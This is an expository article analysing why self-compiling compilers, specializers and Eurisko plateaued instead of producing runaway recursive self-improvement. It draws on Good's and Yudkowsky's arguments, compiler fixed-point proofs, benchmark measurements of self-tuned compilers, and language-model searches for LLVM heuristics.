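# Why self-optimizing compilers and Eurisko did not produce runaway self-improvement

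## The question of runaway self-improvement and the two classic cases

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, then uses the improved version to go further. A program can do this by rewriting its own code or by designing its successor. The process runs away if each improvement makes a larger one possible, and dies down if each makes only a smaller one possible. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the late 1950s over which to expect of intelligent machines, and for most of that time nobody had built the machines in question. Two partial exceptions are the optimizing compiler and Eurisko, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Both improved themselves in some real sense and then levelled off.

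### Good's argument

The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined people setting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and expected an "explosion" to follow. Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the machine that started it "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to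 guess how the later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

An intelligence explosion in this sense differs from very fast economic growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts it with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles within months. Hanson's model includes no minds smarter than human ones, so nothing in it could go on to design still smarter minds.

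Good's argument skips a step. An ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and that one a better one still, without the improvements adding up to very much. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the series can go on forever without the total reaching twice the first improvement. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the explosion as a process in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. In a later reply to critics, which Yudkowsky quotes, he identifies the key assumption, which Good leaves out, as a "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Whether any real system meets that condition is a quantitative question that Good's definition doesn't answer.

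### The multiplier

Yudkowsky introduces the quantity with a nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first human-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom emits more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k low. As the team drew a rod out six inches at a time, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later, after fourteen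 doublings, which multiplied the level by about sixteen thousand.

A little arithmetic shows why so slight an excess over 1 matters. One neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. For k below 1 the total stays finite:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the sum is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Stray neutrons keep appearing in a pile, so at any k below 1 the neutron count settles at a steady level, which is higher when k is higher. This is why the count levelled off after each six-inch pull. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and the count climbs until something brings k back down.

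Applied to software, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of self-improvement leads to. When k is below 1, the gains die out and the program reaches a plateau, where further rounds add little or nothing. Compressing a zip file a second time, for example, saves almost no space. But k can change. A program might begin with k well above 1, use up the easy improvements and drop below it. Its gains would grow before they shrank, whereas the gains of a program with a constant k of 0.5 would shrink from the start. These two patterns are hard to tell apart when only a few rounds were recorded or nobody measured the gains.

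The speed of growth depends on how long a generation lasts as well as on k. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so growth depended on the delayed neutrons and doubling took two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, a program that takes a night to find each improvement and one that takes a millisecond could have the same k but improve by very different amounts in a week.

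Yudkowsky uses the uranium pile as a simple process to start from before turning to a more complicated one, not as proof that minds must run away too. "No argument by analogy is intended," he writes in a footnote. He also notes two differences. An intelligent agent would look for a way around whatever was holding it back, whereas bricks don't push the cadmium rod back out. And Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, while nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to make a forecast like that.

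The multiplier is still useful for sorting opinions. Someone who expects an "intelligence fizzle", with k below 1, can argue that most interesting tasks demand exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. Suppose that w units of work on self-improvement return log(w), and that the program reinvests its returns. It then gets log(w), log(w + log(w)) and so on. For w = 1,000, in base-10 logarithms, that gives 3, then 3.0013, then 3.0013 again, so the returns level off almost immediately. With k slightly above 1, AI would add to steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expects an explosion, partly because humans have made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could put its gains straight back into its own hardware and algorithms.

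### Two programs that improved themselves

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. It turns a line such as "total = price × quantity" into instructions to fetch two numbers, multiply them and store the result. An optimizing compiler looks for machine code that does the same thing faster or in less memory. If the source code contains 60 × 60 × 24, the compiler can calculate 86,400 once, during translation, so that the finished program doesn't have to do the multiplication every time it runs.

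Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can use it to compile its own source code. The new copy may run faster than the old one, and they can use it to compile the same source code again. Repeating this yields some improvement and then stalls, even though in theory it is recursive self-improvement with no human ingenuity in the loop. Yudkowsky uses repeated self-compilation as his stock example of a process that does not lead to an explosion.

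Eurisko worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but may be wrong. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes them as rules that guide a program toward fruitful topics, productive experiments and plausible hypotheses. While working on numbers, Eurisko arrived at the heuristic that, roughly, if you are going to use the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute that inverse. For example, factoring is the inverse of multiplication, and finding every way to factor a number takes far longer than multiplying two numbers.

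Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that had used heuristics to explore mathematics but could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the project, treats each heuristic as a concept the program can examine and modify, like a number or a weapon. Eurisko could therefore revise the rules it used to make revisions. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes it as a program that "learns by discovery". It worked in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional microchips and a science-fiction war game, and its fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982. But its self-improvements did not lead to enough new ones to keep the process going.

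### What the cases might show

People who cite the two programs usually have one of two explanations in mind. One is that the programs stopped improving because they lacked general cognition, so a machine that had it could keep going. The other is that every self-improving system eventually uses up the improvements it can reach.

General cognition here means the ability to understand and solve problems across many fields, including how one's own program works and could be redesigned. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, only played chess. An optimizing compiler is about as narrow. Eurisko is harder to classify, since it applied the same methods in different fields and had at least some access to its own workings.

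If the programs stopped because they lacked general cognition, they don't refute Good's argument, and the question becomes how much general cognition an intelligence explosion requires. Yudkowsky guesses that it would take much more than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less than a fast, parallel version of the mathematician John von Neumann. If self-improvement always exhausts itself, even that von Neumann would soon stop improving. Both explanations could be true, since general cognition might raise the limit on self-improvement without removing it.

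The two cases may show little either way. Neither program came close to Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so neither tests his claim as he stated it. At most they test the much bolder claim that quite simple programs could start runaway self-improvement. Histories of improvement also vary more than two examples would suggest. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating, while evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concludes that no single law governs the returns on cognitive effort, and he warns against choosing whichever past case resembles the outcome one already expects.

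Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about runaway self-improvement. A proof can establish that every procedure fitting its definitions must stop, but the definitions may be flawed. Yudkowsky gives the example of defining self-improvement as a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it). One can then prove that self-improvement proceeds only as the logarithm of time. This result limits a real intelligence explosion only if powerful inventions require such a rise, and he thinks they plainly don't. Measurements can show the size of an effect, such as how much faster a compiler becomes by compiling itself, on particular test programs and a particular processor, but they don't establish its cause.

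A case report gives far more detail, usually about one program and from the person who knew it best. In Eurisko's case that person, Lenat, also took part in the process. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. When progress slows in such a collaboration, readers can't tell from the report alone whether the program's rules or its author's help stopped producing improvements.

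Experimenters can separate causes by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest. For example, they can put a more capable model into the same self-improvement loop and see whether the plateau moves. If it does, limited ability was at least part of what held the loop back; if it doesn't, the limit probably lies in the task or in the loop itself. But experiments are short, and a run of a few days can't rule out a plateau that would have appeared after a year. The historical record of research covers decades of work by humans, the one kind of agent that undoubtedly has general cognition, using tools that they keep improving. However, the number of researchers, their funding and their computers often grew over the same decades, so a steady rate of progress may hide falling returns on each hour of work.

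## Theory: why an optimizing compiler run on itself stops improving

When an optimizing compiler compiles its own source code, the new copy may take less time to compile a program, but it produces the same machine code as the old one. Compiling the source again with the new copy therefore produces an identical compiler. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that some compilers don't meet and that Eurisko didn't meet.

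### The proof

Suppose a programmer writes an optimizing compiler in the language it translates. Call its source code S. S describes a function F, which turns any source program into optimized machine code. A processor can't run S as it stands, so the programmer first translates it with an older compiler, C0, which might do no optimizing at all. If C(S) stands for the machine code that compiler C produces from S, three rounds look like this:

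C1 = C0(S)

C2 = C1(S)

C3 = C2(S)

C0 translates correctly, so C1 does what S describes, which is to compute F. C1 runs slowly, because C0 produced its machine code, but the code that C1 itself produces is as good as S can make it. C2 is therefore F(S), the optimized translation of S. Optimizing a program doesn't change what it does, so C2 also computes F, only faster. It follows that C3 is F(S) as well:

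C3 = C2(S) = F(S) = C1(S) = C2

C3 and every later copy match C2 bit for bit. F(S) is a fixed point, meaning that repeating the procedure returns the same result. If C1 takes 100 seconds to compile S and optimization cuts that by a fifth, C2 and C3 each take 80 seconds. Compiling the compiler with itself makes it faster once but doesn't make it better at optimizing. C1 does optimize better than C0, but that gain came from the person who wrote S.

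Compiler writers rely on this result to catch mistakes. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes the "compiler bootstrap test", in which they compile a compiler with itself and check that C2 and C3 are identical. Goerigk proved that they must be identical if C0 and S are correct, the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, every compilation finishes, and the hardware works. *The magic mix*, which makes the same argument, mentions a harmless feature that breaks the match, a version number that the compiler updates inside itself at each recompilation. Someone hoping for runaway self-improvement would want C3 to differ from C2, but compiler writers would take a difference as a reason to look for a bug. A match doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, though, since the test only exercises the features that the compiler's own source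 code uses.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the self-optimizing compiler to a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there, because he spends the interest. If he kept buying bonds with the interest, his income from them would grow exponentially. To tell the two situations apart, Yudkowsky asks whether an unexpected $10,000 would raise the friend's earning power. A similar test for a compiler is to move it to a processor ten times as fast. C2 would finish in a tenth of the time but produce exactly the same machine code.

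### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky pointed out an exception in 2008. Suppose a compiler has too many possible optimizations to try them all, so it applies whatever it has found when its time runs out. A faster copy tries more before the deadline and may produce better machine code. C3 can then differ from C2, because the output depends on the compiler's speed as well as the source code.

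In his example, optimization makes the compiler 20% faster, and a compiler that gets more done finds proportionally more speed-up, which he calls an unrealistic assumption. Let the unoptimized compiler have a speed of 1, and let s(n) be the speed after n rounds. Then:

s(n+1) = 1 + 0.2 × s(n)

The speed starts at 1 and rises to 1.20, 1.24, 1.248 and then 1.2496. Each gain is a fifth of the one before. At the limit, another round doesn't change the speed s, so s = 1 + 0.2s and s = 1.25. In the terms of Fermi's pile, k is 0.2, and the first gain of 0.2 grows to a total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

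Every round translates the same S from scratch, so the formula starts again from 1 each time. The compiler can't remove the same wasted instruction twice, and the second round adds only the extra 0.04 that it finds by having more time to search. The gains from three rounds therefore don't multiply to 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, which would be a gain of 73%.

Other assumptions about the returns on searching lead to other outcomes:

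| Speed after the next round | First three rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.2s | 1.20, 1.24, 1.25 | settles at 1.25 |
| 1 + 0.9s | 1.90, 2.71, 3.44 | settles at 10 |
| 1 + s | 2, 3, 4 | rises by 1 every round, without limit |
| 1 + 1.1s | 2.10, 3.31, 4.64 | rises by ever larger steps |
| 1 + 2√s | 3, 4.46, 5.23 | settles near 5.83 |
| 1 + 10√s | 11, 34.2, 59.5 | settles near 102 |

With linear returns, the compiler's speed levels off if the coefficient is below 1 and grows without limit if it is 1 or more. But a coefficient of 1 requires that doubling the search always doubles the speed-up, no matter how many optimizations the compiler has already tried. If good optimizations get harder to find, a square root is a more natural guess, where quadrupling the search only doubles the speed-up.

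Under the rule 1 + 2√s, the speed settles where s = 1 + 2√s. Solving for √s gives 1 + √2, so s is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. A higher current speed always gives a higher next speed, and 5.83 leads to 5.83 again, so any speed below 5.83 leads to another speed below it. The speeds keep rising but stay under this ceiling, so they converge. The same argument works for a logarithm, or for any other steadily rising rule whose output eventually falls below the current speed.

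The rule 1 + 10√s converges too, but its gains rise before they fall. Over the first five rounds they are 10, 23.2, 25.3, 18.7 and 11.3. Someone who watched only the first three rounds would see an accelerating process and might well predict a runaway, even though the formula stayed the same throughout and its returns were diminishing from the start.

These results depend heavily on the compiler starting over from S in each round. Suppose instead that a program keeps its old gains and adds new ones of a different kind, so that the next speed is s + √s. The returns diminish exactly as before, but the speed now has no limit. It is roughly n²/4 after n rounds, or about 2,500 after 100 rounds. Diminishing returns therefore produce a plateau when each round's gains have to come from the same unchanged material, but not by themselves.

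A real compiler with a coefficient above 1 couldn't keep improving forever either. If its list of possible optimizations is finite, a fast enough copy will finish the list before the deadline. After that, extra speed doesn't affect the output, and the proof about C2 and C3 applies again. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation of why self-optimizing compilers don't take off. He says that a process that takes its own output as input can get stuck for a very long time if that output is flat or bounded.

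### Specializers that process themselves

A more elaborate kind of self-application also ends in a fixed point. It involves specializers, or partial evaluators, which take a program and part of its input and produce a version of the program that needs only the rest of the input. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) illustrates this with a program that raises any number to any power. If the power will always be 2, a specializer can turn this into a program that squares numbers. A good specializer fills in the 2 and also simplifies the code, so the new program may run much faster.

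In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described what happens when a specializer works on an interpreter, a program that takes another program and its input and carries out the instructions directly. Specialists often call the specializer "mix". The three results, known as the Futamura projections, are:

1. mix(interpreter, program) = a compiled version of the program
2. mix(mix, interpreter) = a compiler
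3. mix(mix, mix) = a compiler generator

In the first line, the specializer, mix, is given the program the interpreter will run but not that program's input. It produces a program that does the same job without the interpreter, as a compiler does. Compiling many programs this way means giving mix the same interpreter every time, so the second line specializes mix itself to that interpreter, which yields a standalone compiler. Making compilers for many languages means giving mix a copy of itself every time, and specializing mix to that copy yields a program that turns any suitable interpreter into a compiler.

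Each line applies the tool at a higher level than the one before, and it is natural to ask what a fourth would produce. Glück (2009), in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?*, examines what happens when the compiler generator gets mix itself as its input. By construction, the generator does to any input y what mix(mix, y) would do. Putting mix in place of y gives:

generator(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = generator

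The generator returns an exact copy of itself. Researchers in Copenhagen nicknamed this the "mixpoint", and Futamura said that a fifth projection was hard to imagine because nothing was left to specialize.

As Glück points out, this result follows from the structure of the third projection, so it holds however good the specializer is. A very good specializer would produce a much better compiler generator than a poor one, but that generator would also reproduce itself exactly, so improvement would stop just as early.

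The three projections first ran in full on a computer in Copenhagen in 1985, according to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013). Glück reports that making the generator from itself is faster in practice than running mix(mix, mix), although both produce the same program. As with C1 and C2, the speed improves but the product stays the same. Self-application is also hard to do well. Williams and Perugini judge that performance problems make the projections impractical with the self-applicable specializers for C, Scheme and Prolog. Graal, a compiler system from Oracle, contains a specializer written in the language it specializes, but that specializer is designed for a particular type of interpreter, so it can't process itself efficiently.

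The three projections speed up different jobs. The first makes a program run faster, the second makes compiling faster, and the third makes building compilers faster. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) gives an illustrative calculation in which a tenfold speed-up from each projection combines into a thousandfold one. Even with those figures, a finished program would run only ten times as fast as it did under the interpreter.

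Glück does find a use for the fourth step. If the generator is given a different specializer, it produces a different generator, perhaps with abilities the old one lacked. The process can therefore produce something new, but only if someone supplies a new specializer. Glück tested a related method in *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, where three steps of this kind produced the same generator that Gomard and Jones had made two decades earlier by having a specializer process itself.

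### No compiler is the best possible

A compiler that has reached its fixed point is still not perfect, because a perfect optimizing compiler can't exist. Pereira, in *Introduction to Code Analysis and Optimization*, defines one as a compiler that turns every program into the smallest program with the same behavior. He shows that such a compiler could be used to determine whether any given program ever outputs anything, which is known to be impossible.

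A similar proof uses the better-known halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof considers any program that needs no input, with the instructions that print results deleted. If what remains runs forever, it does nothing else, so the smallest equivalent program is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, and a perfect compiler would have to produce that loop. If what remains stops, a correct compiler can't produce the loop, because the loop never stops. Anyone with a perfect compiler could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether the compiled program was the loop. Since Turing proved that the halting problem can't be solved, no compiler is perfect.

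A stronger result, which computer scientists jokingly call the full employment theorem for compiler writers, is that for every optimizing compiler there is a better one. Ward (2001) gave a short proof in a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers. For any correct compiler B, there must be some silent, never-ending program P that B fails to reduce to the one-line loop, or B would solve the halting problem. A new compiler B′ can first check whether its input is P. If it is, B′ outputs the loop, and otherwise it does whatever B would do. B′ therefore produces better output than B on P and the same output on every other program.

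If B always finishes, we can construct P explicitly. P runs B on P's own source code, stops if B produces the one-line loop, and otherwise runs forever. If B produced the loop, P would stop, so B would have translated it incorrectly. A correct B must therefore produce something else, which means that P runs forever and B has failed to shrink it to the loop.

The same recipe then works on B′ to give B″, and so on, so a simple program could produce an endless series of compilers, each provably better than the last. Self-improvement therefore does not logically have to end, even for compilers. But these improvements would be useless, because each step only improves the translation of one contrived program that nobody wants to run. Good's argument depends on improvements that matter, and an endless series of improvements need not include any.

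The compiler therefore stops improving at C2 because S contains a fixed list of transformations, such as working out 60 × 60 × 24 in advance or deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses. Once the compiler has applied these to itself, it has none left to apply, though many other improvements exist. If a programmer adds another transformation to S, self-compilation may give one more round of speed-up. The theorem does not establish how much such additions would help. A given compiler might produce code within 1% of the best possible speed for every program people use, or code that runs at half that speed, and only measurements can narrow this down.

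### Programs that change what they compute

The proof about C2 and C3 also doesn't apply to the compilers B, B′ and B″, because each computes a slightly different function. The proof substitutes F(S) for both C1(S) and C2(S), which requires C1 and C2 to compute the same function and receive the same S. If a program replaces F with a new function, or rewrites S before the next round, the two results can differ. The later versions might get better, get worse, or repeat in a cycle, and the proof doesn't determine which.

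A program that rewrites itself need not plateau, even though it is still a fixed program underneath. The processor's rules never change, and without outside input the first version determines all the later ones. But a short, fixed program can print the digits of π for as long as its memory lasts without falling into a repeating pattern. The compiler stops changing because it applies a fixed function to the same input each time, whereas a program that rewrites itself takes its latest version as its new input.

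A deterministic program with finite memory and no outside input can't improve forever, because it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, so no actual program has stopped improving because it ran out of states. The compiler proof can't explain why Eurisko stopped, because Eurisko could change its own rules, including the rules that made the changes, and it also had Lenat's help.

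## Measurement: what compilers have gained from compiling and tuning themselves

An improved compiler may translate programs faster, produce faster machine code, or find optimizations that were missing from its list. Most published measurements concern translation time. But self-compilation normally speeds a compiler up only once. To keep improving itself, the compiler would have to find new optimizations that help it find more.

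### The bootstrap test

A normal build of GCC, a free compiler that many Linux systems use, includes the compiler bootstrap test. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build produces C1, C2 and C3 in turn, then compares C2 with C3.

According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch may indicate a serious bug. By default, the build leaves debugging information out of C2 and strips it from C3 before comparing them, so a match also shows that producing this information doesn't change the instructions. On a few systems the files always differ, and builders have to turn the comparison off. The guide mentions a fourth build as a way around faults in the computer's existing compiler, not as a way to gain speed.

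### Compilers tuned on records of their own work

Source code alone doesn't show which parts of a program will run most often, so profile-guided optimization measures this. Developers build a copy of the program with counters in it and run it on typical work. This produces a profile, which records how often each function ran and which way each branch went. Developers then compile the original source again, and the compiler uses the profile to favor the common cases.

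When the program is a compiler, its own source code is convenient training material. Developers tune the final build of Clang, the C and C++ compiler of the open-source LLVM project, on a record of Clang compiling its own source code.

LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives timings for version 7 on a 48-core machine. A plain Clang built Clang in 253 seconds. Profile-guided and link-time optimization together cut this to 203 seconds. Link-time optimization works across parts of a program that the compiler would otherwise optimize separately. BOLT, a tool that rearranges finished machine code to put the most frequently run parts close together, cut the time to 180 seconds, 29% less than plain Clang took.

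The improvements overlap. BOLT saved more than 50 seconds when the developers applied it to plain Clang, but only 23 when they applied it after the other two techniques. It hardly changed the number of instructions the processor executed, but it reduced how often the processor failed to find the next instruction in its cache, from 22 times per thousand instructions to 15.

The tuned Clang also built other software faster, though by less. BOLT cut the time to compile the database program mysqld from 136 seconds to 126, and adding a profile of Clang compiling mysqld brought it to 125. None of this tuning changed the machine code Clang produced for other programs.

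Several other measurements show gains of a similar size. *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) tests Clang on Arm processors, and Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* covers the official Windows version. Rust's *Optimized build of the compiler* gives figures for rustc, the Rust compiler, which uses LLVM to generate machine code. File Descriptor Two's *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster* describes a test of GCC 16, and daily.dev summarizes the results.

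| Compiler | Tuning | Baseline | Gain in compile speed or time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.3 | profile | ordinary build | about 7% | GCC |
| GCC 16 | profile, stronger optimization, tuning to one processor | Linux distribution's GCC, already link-time optimized | 12–24% | daily.dev |
| Clang for Windows | profile | earlier release build | about 22% | Phoronix |
| Clang 20 on Arm | profile, link-time, BOLT | standard build | 27% | Yakubova and Meijer |
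| rustc | profile | build without it | up to 15% | Rust |
| rustc | link-time | build without it | up to 10% | Rust |

The figures can't be used to rank the compilers, because the baselines and test programs differ. The rustc figures are best cases, and the GCC 16 test timed each build only twice. Other comparisons involve a second change besides the tuning. For example, Qt's code editor uses a Clang-based tool to analyze programs, and Qt switched to a profile-tuned build and a newer version of the tool at the same time. The tool's response times fell by 20% to 34% on four platforms. On the fifth, where the old version already had profile tuning, they fell by 12% to 15%, so the newer version may account for some of the gain on the other four.

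The choice of training programs can also inflate the measured gains. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (2022), a contributor's account of a year's work on rustc, calls one improvement partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the team was tuning rustc on some of the same programs it used to measure rustc's speed. A poor match between training and use can slow a compiler down. Yakubova and Meijer found that an earlier Clang, tuned on C++ code, took 4% longer to compile SQLite, a database written in C. Adding C programs to the training fixed the problem and gave Clang 19 a further 6% improvement, but Clang 20 gained almost nothing from the same addition.

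### A second round of tuning

If the counters track steps in the source code, developers gain nothing more by profiling the tuned compiler and rebuilding it with the new profile. Tuning doesn't change what the compiler computes, so the tuned compiler goes through the same steps on the same training programs and produces the same counts. The same source and counts then produce the same compiler, so further gains require new information or a new technique.

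The rustc team tried to get new information through call-site aware profiling, which adds a second round of profiling that distinguishes between the places in a program that call a function. Some trials showed no improvement, while others saved a fair number of processor cycles. Each trial required another rebuild of LLVM and rustc, so the contributor working on it dropped the idea for the time being.

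Another change came closer to testing whether a better compiler builds a better successor. The team switched from LLVM 13 to LLVM 14 for compiling the copy of LLVM inside rustc. The new build was hardly any faster, but its peak memory use fell by 4.75% on average.

In 2022, training on a wider range of programs cut the number of instructions that rustc needed by an average of 2.48%. Four later refinements to the profiles and training programs each brought gains of between 0.34% and 0.75%. Then link-time optimization, a different technique, brought 4.10%. The contributor thought there was more to find, but noted that the number of such techniques is limited. These gains do not measure k, the multiplier, because people thought of each step. The faster rustc did not help them think of the next one, except perhaps by saving its developers some waiting time.

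Google has run a similar process continuously on its own software. *AutoFDO* (Chen 2016) describes a system that profiles programs on production machines and uses the results to optimize later releases. It made benchmarks run 10.5% faster on average, about 85% of the gain from traditional profiling. Its designers aimed for a stable speed-up across releases. Repeated profiling maintains the gain as the code changes, but the gains don't compound from one release to the next.

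People still have to supply most of the improvements, and some of their work only offsets slowdowns caused by other changes. *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* (2025) reports that new features and bug fixes tend to slow rustc down unless someone works on its speed. Compile times fell by 3.19% on average between 20 May and 30 June and by 2.65% between July and early December. Moving the tests to a new machine cut compile times by about 20%. An upgrade to LLVM 21 reduced the number of instructions by 1.70%, but measured compile times rose by 0.26%, which the developer could not explain.

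One of that year's fixes removed waste that had remained in rustc even though it compiles itself. A frequently run part of the compiler was calculating a value needed only for debugging messages. A person noticed this and changed the source code to skip the calculation unless the messages were requested, which saved more than 3% of instructions in the best case.

### Superoptimizers

A superoptimizer searches directly for the best machine code, whereas an ordinary compiler applies the optimizations on its list. The simplest superoptimizer tries every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that does the same job as the original code.

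This can turn up tricks that nobody thought to list. The obvious way to remove a number's minus sign is to test whether the number is negative and jump to different instructions if it is, but three instructions can do it without a jump. The first fills a word with copies of the number's sign bit, which gives 0 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The second flips the number's bits if that word is −1, and the third subtracts the word. For −5, flipping the bits gives 4, and subtracting −1 gives 5.

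The cost of the search grows exponentially with the length of the code. Suppose there are 50 choices for each instruction, counting the different places it can take its numbers from (real processors offer many more), and the superoptimizer tries a million sequences per second:

| Instructions | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | an eighth of a second |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 5 minutes |
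| 7 | 781 billion | 9 days |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 15 months |
| 10 | 98 quadrillion | 3,100 years |

Testing sequences on a few inputs eliminates most of the wrong ones, but a sequence that passes can still fail on other inputs. The superoptimizer can't test every input, because a single 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible values. It has to prove that the old and new code are equivalent, and such proofs generally get harder as the code gets longer. Developers can reduce the computation by skipping sequences that can't work or by sampling at random, but random sampling doesn't guarantee finding the shortest program.

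A superoptimizer gains very little from speeding itself up. In the example above, each additional instruction multiplies the computing needed by 50. Doubling the superoptimizer's speed lengthens the programs it can search in the same time by log 2 / log 50, or about 0.18 of an instruction. Program length grows only with the logarithm of speed, which is the pattern behind the "intelligence fizzle".

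Unlike a profile-guided build, a superoptimizer finds new optimizations, which developers can add to an ordinary compiler so that it produces better code. The superoptimizer may run faster when compiled with the improved compiler, but its next search is otherwise just as hard.

### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a rough estimate that advances in compiler optimization double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 3.9% a year. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would become 4,096 times as fast over the same 18 years.

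Proebsting calculated his figure by assuming that compiler optimizations make typical programs four times as fast and that people had been working on optimization for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18. He also proposed testing this by running programs with and without optimization, and Scott did so in *On Proebsting's Law*. A 2015 post on the blog Computational Complexity cites a paper as evidence for the law, but adds that the law may give compiler research too little credit because some compiler optimizations later move into hardware.

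An experiment of this kind averages the total gain over the years, so it can't show whether most of the gain came early, which matters for judging diminishing returns. Compiling the same programs with compilers from different years and running the results on one machine would show the gain in each period. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, quotes Proebsting's suggestion that programmer productivity might be a more fruitful field of research than optimization.

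Even at face value, Proebsting's law measures gains from optimizations that people invented, not self-improvement, although compilers compiled their successors throughout those decades. A steady 3.9% a year is exponential growth, but it depended on researchers' continued work.

### Language models that write compiler heuristics

Language models can now do part of that inventing. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Cornell University that searches for better LLVM heuristics. It uses AlphaEvolve, a general method in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an evolutionary search builds on the versions that score well. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with each proposed heuristic, uses it to compile a large program, and scores the heuristic by the size or speed of the result. A separate tuner can adjust the heuristic's numerical settings.

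Most of the experiments concern inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This saves the work of the call and often allows further simplifications, but the copies can make the program larger. With 100 calls, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of choices about which to inline. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large program, so compilers use heuristics.

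In the first experiment, Magellan searched for an inlining heuristic that would make a Google search program smaller, starting from a rule that never inlined anything. When the language model could use only 38 measurements that people had chosen in advance, such as how many places call a function, the search plateaued at 4.27% below the size LLVM's own heuristic gave. When the model could write the whole heuristic and inspect any part of the code around a call, the search started from a worse position but reached 5.23%. Both searches took a day and a half. The limited set of measurements therefore caused at least part of the plateau at 4.27%.

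Magellan's new heuristic took 143 lines of code, against 2,115 for LLVM's, which had been tuned by hand for decades. Across more than ten other Google programs, it reduced size by an average of 8.79% compared with LLVM's heuristic. Google already had a neural network making the same decisions, and that network achieved 8.52%, so Magellan improved on the best existing alternative by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

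Improving speed was harder. Chen and colleagues used Clang itself as the test program, so a heuristic that produced faster code would also produce a faster compiler. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, starting from a rule that never inlines, stopped improving after 60 rounds, with a Clang 2.4% slower than the one LLVM's heuristic gave. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started from the same rule and still hadn't beaten LLVM after 100 rounds, or about a week. But when it started from the best heuristic that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it beat LLVM by 0.61%.

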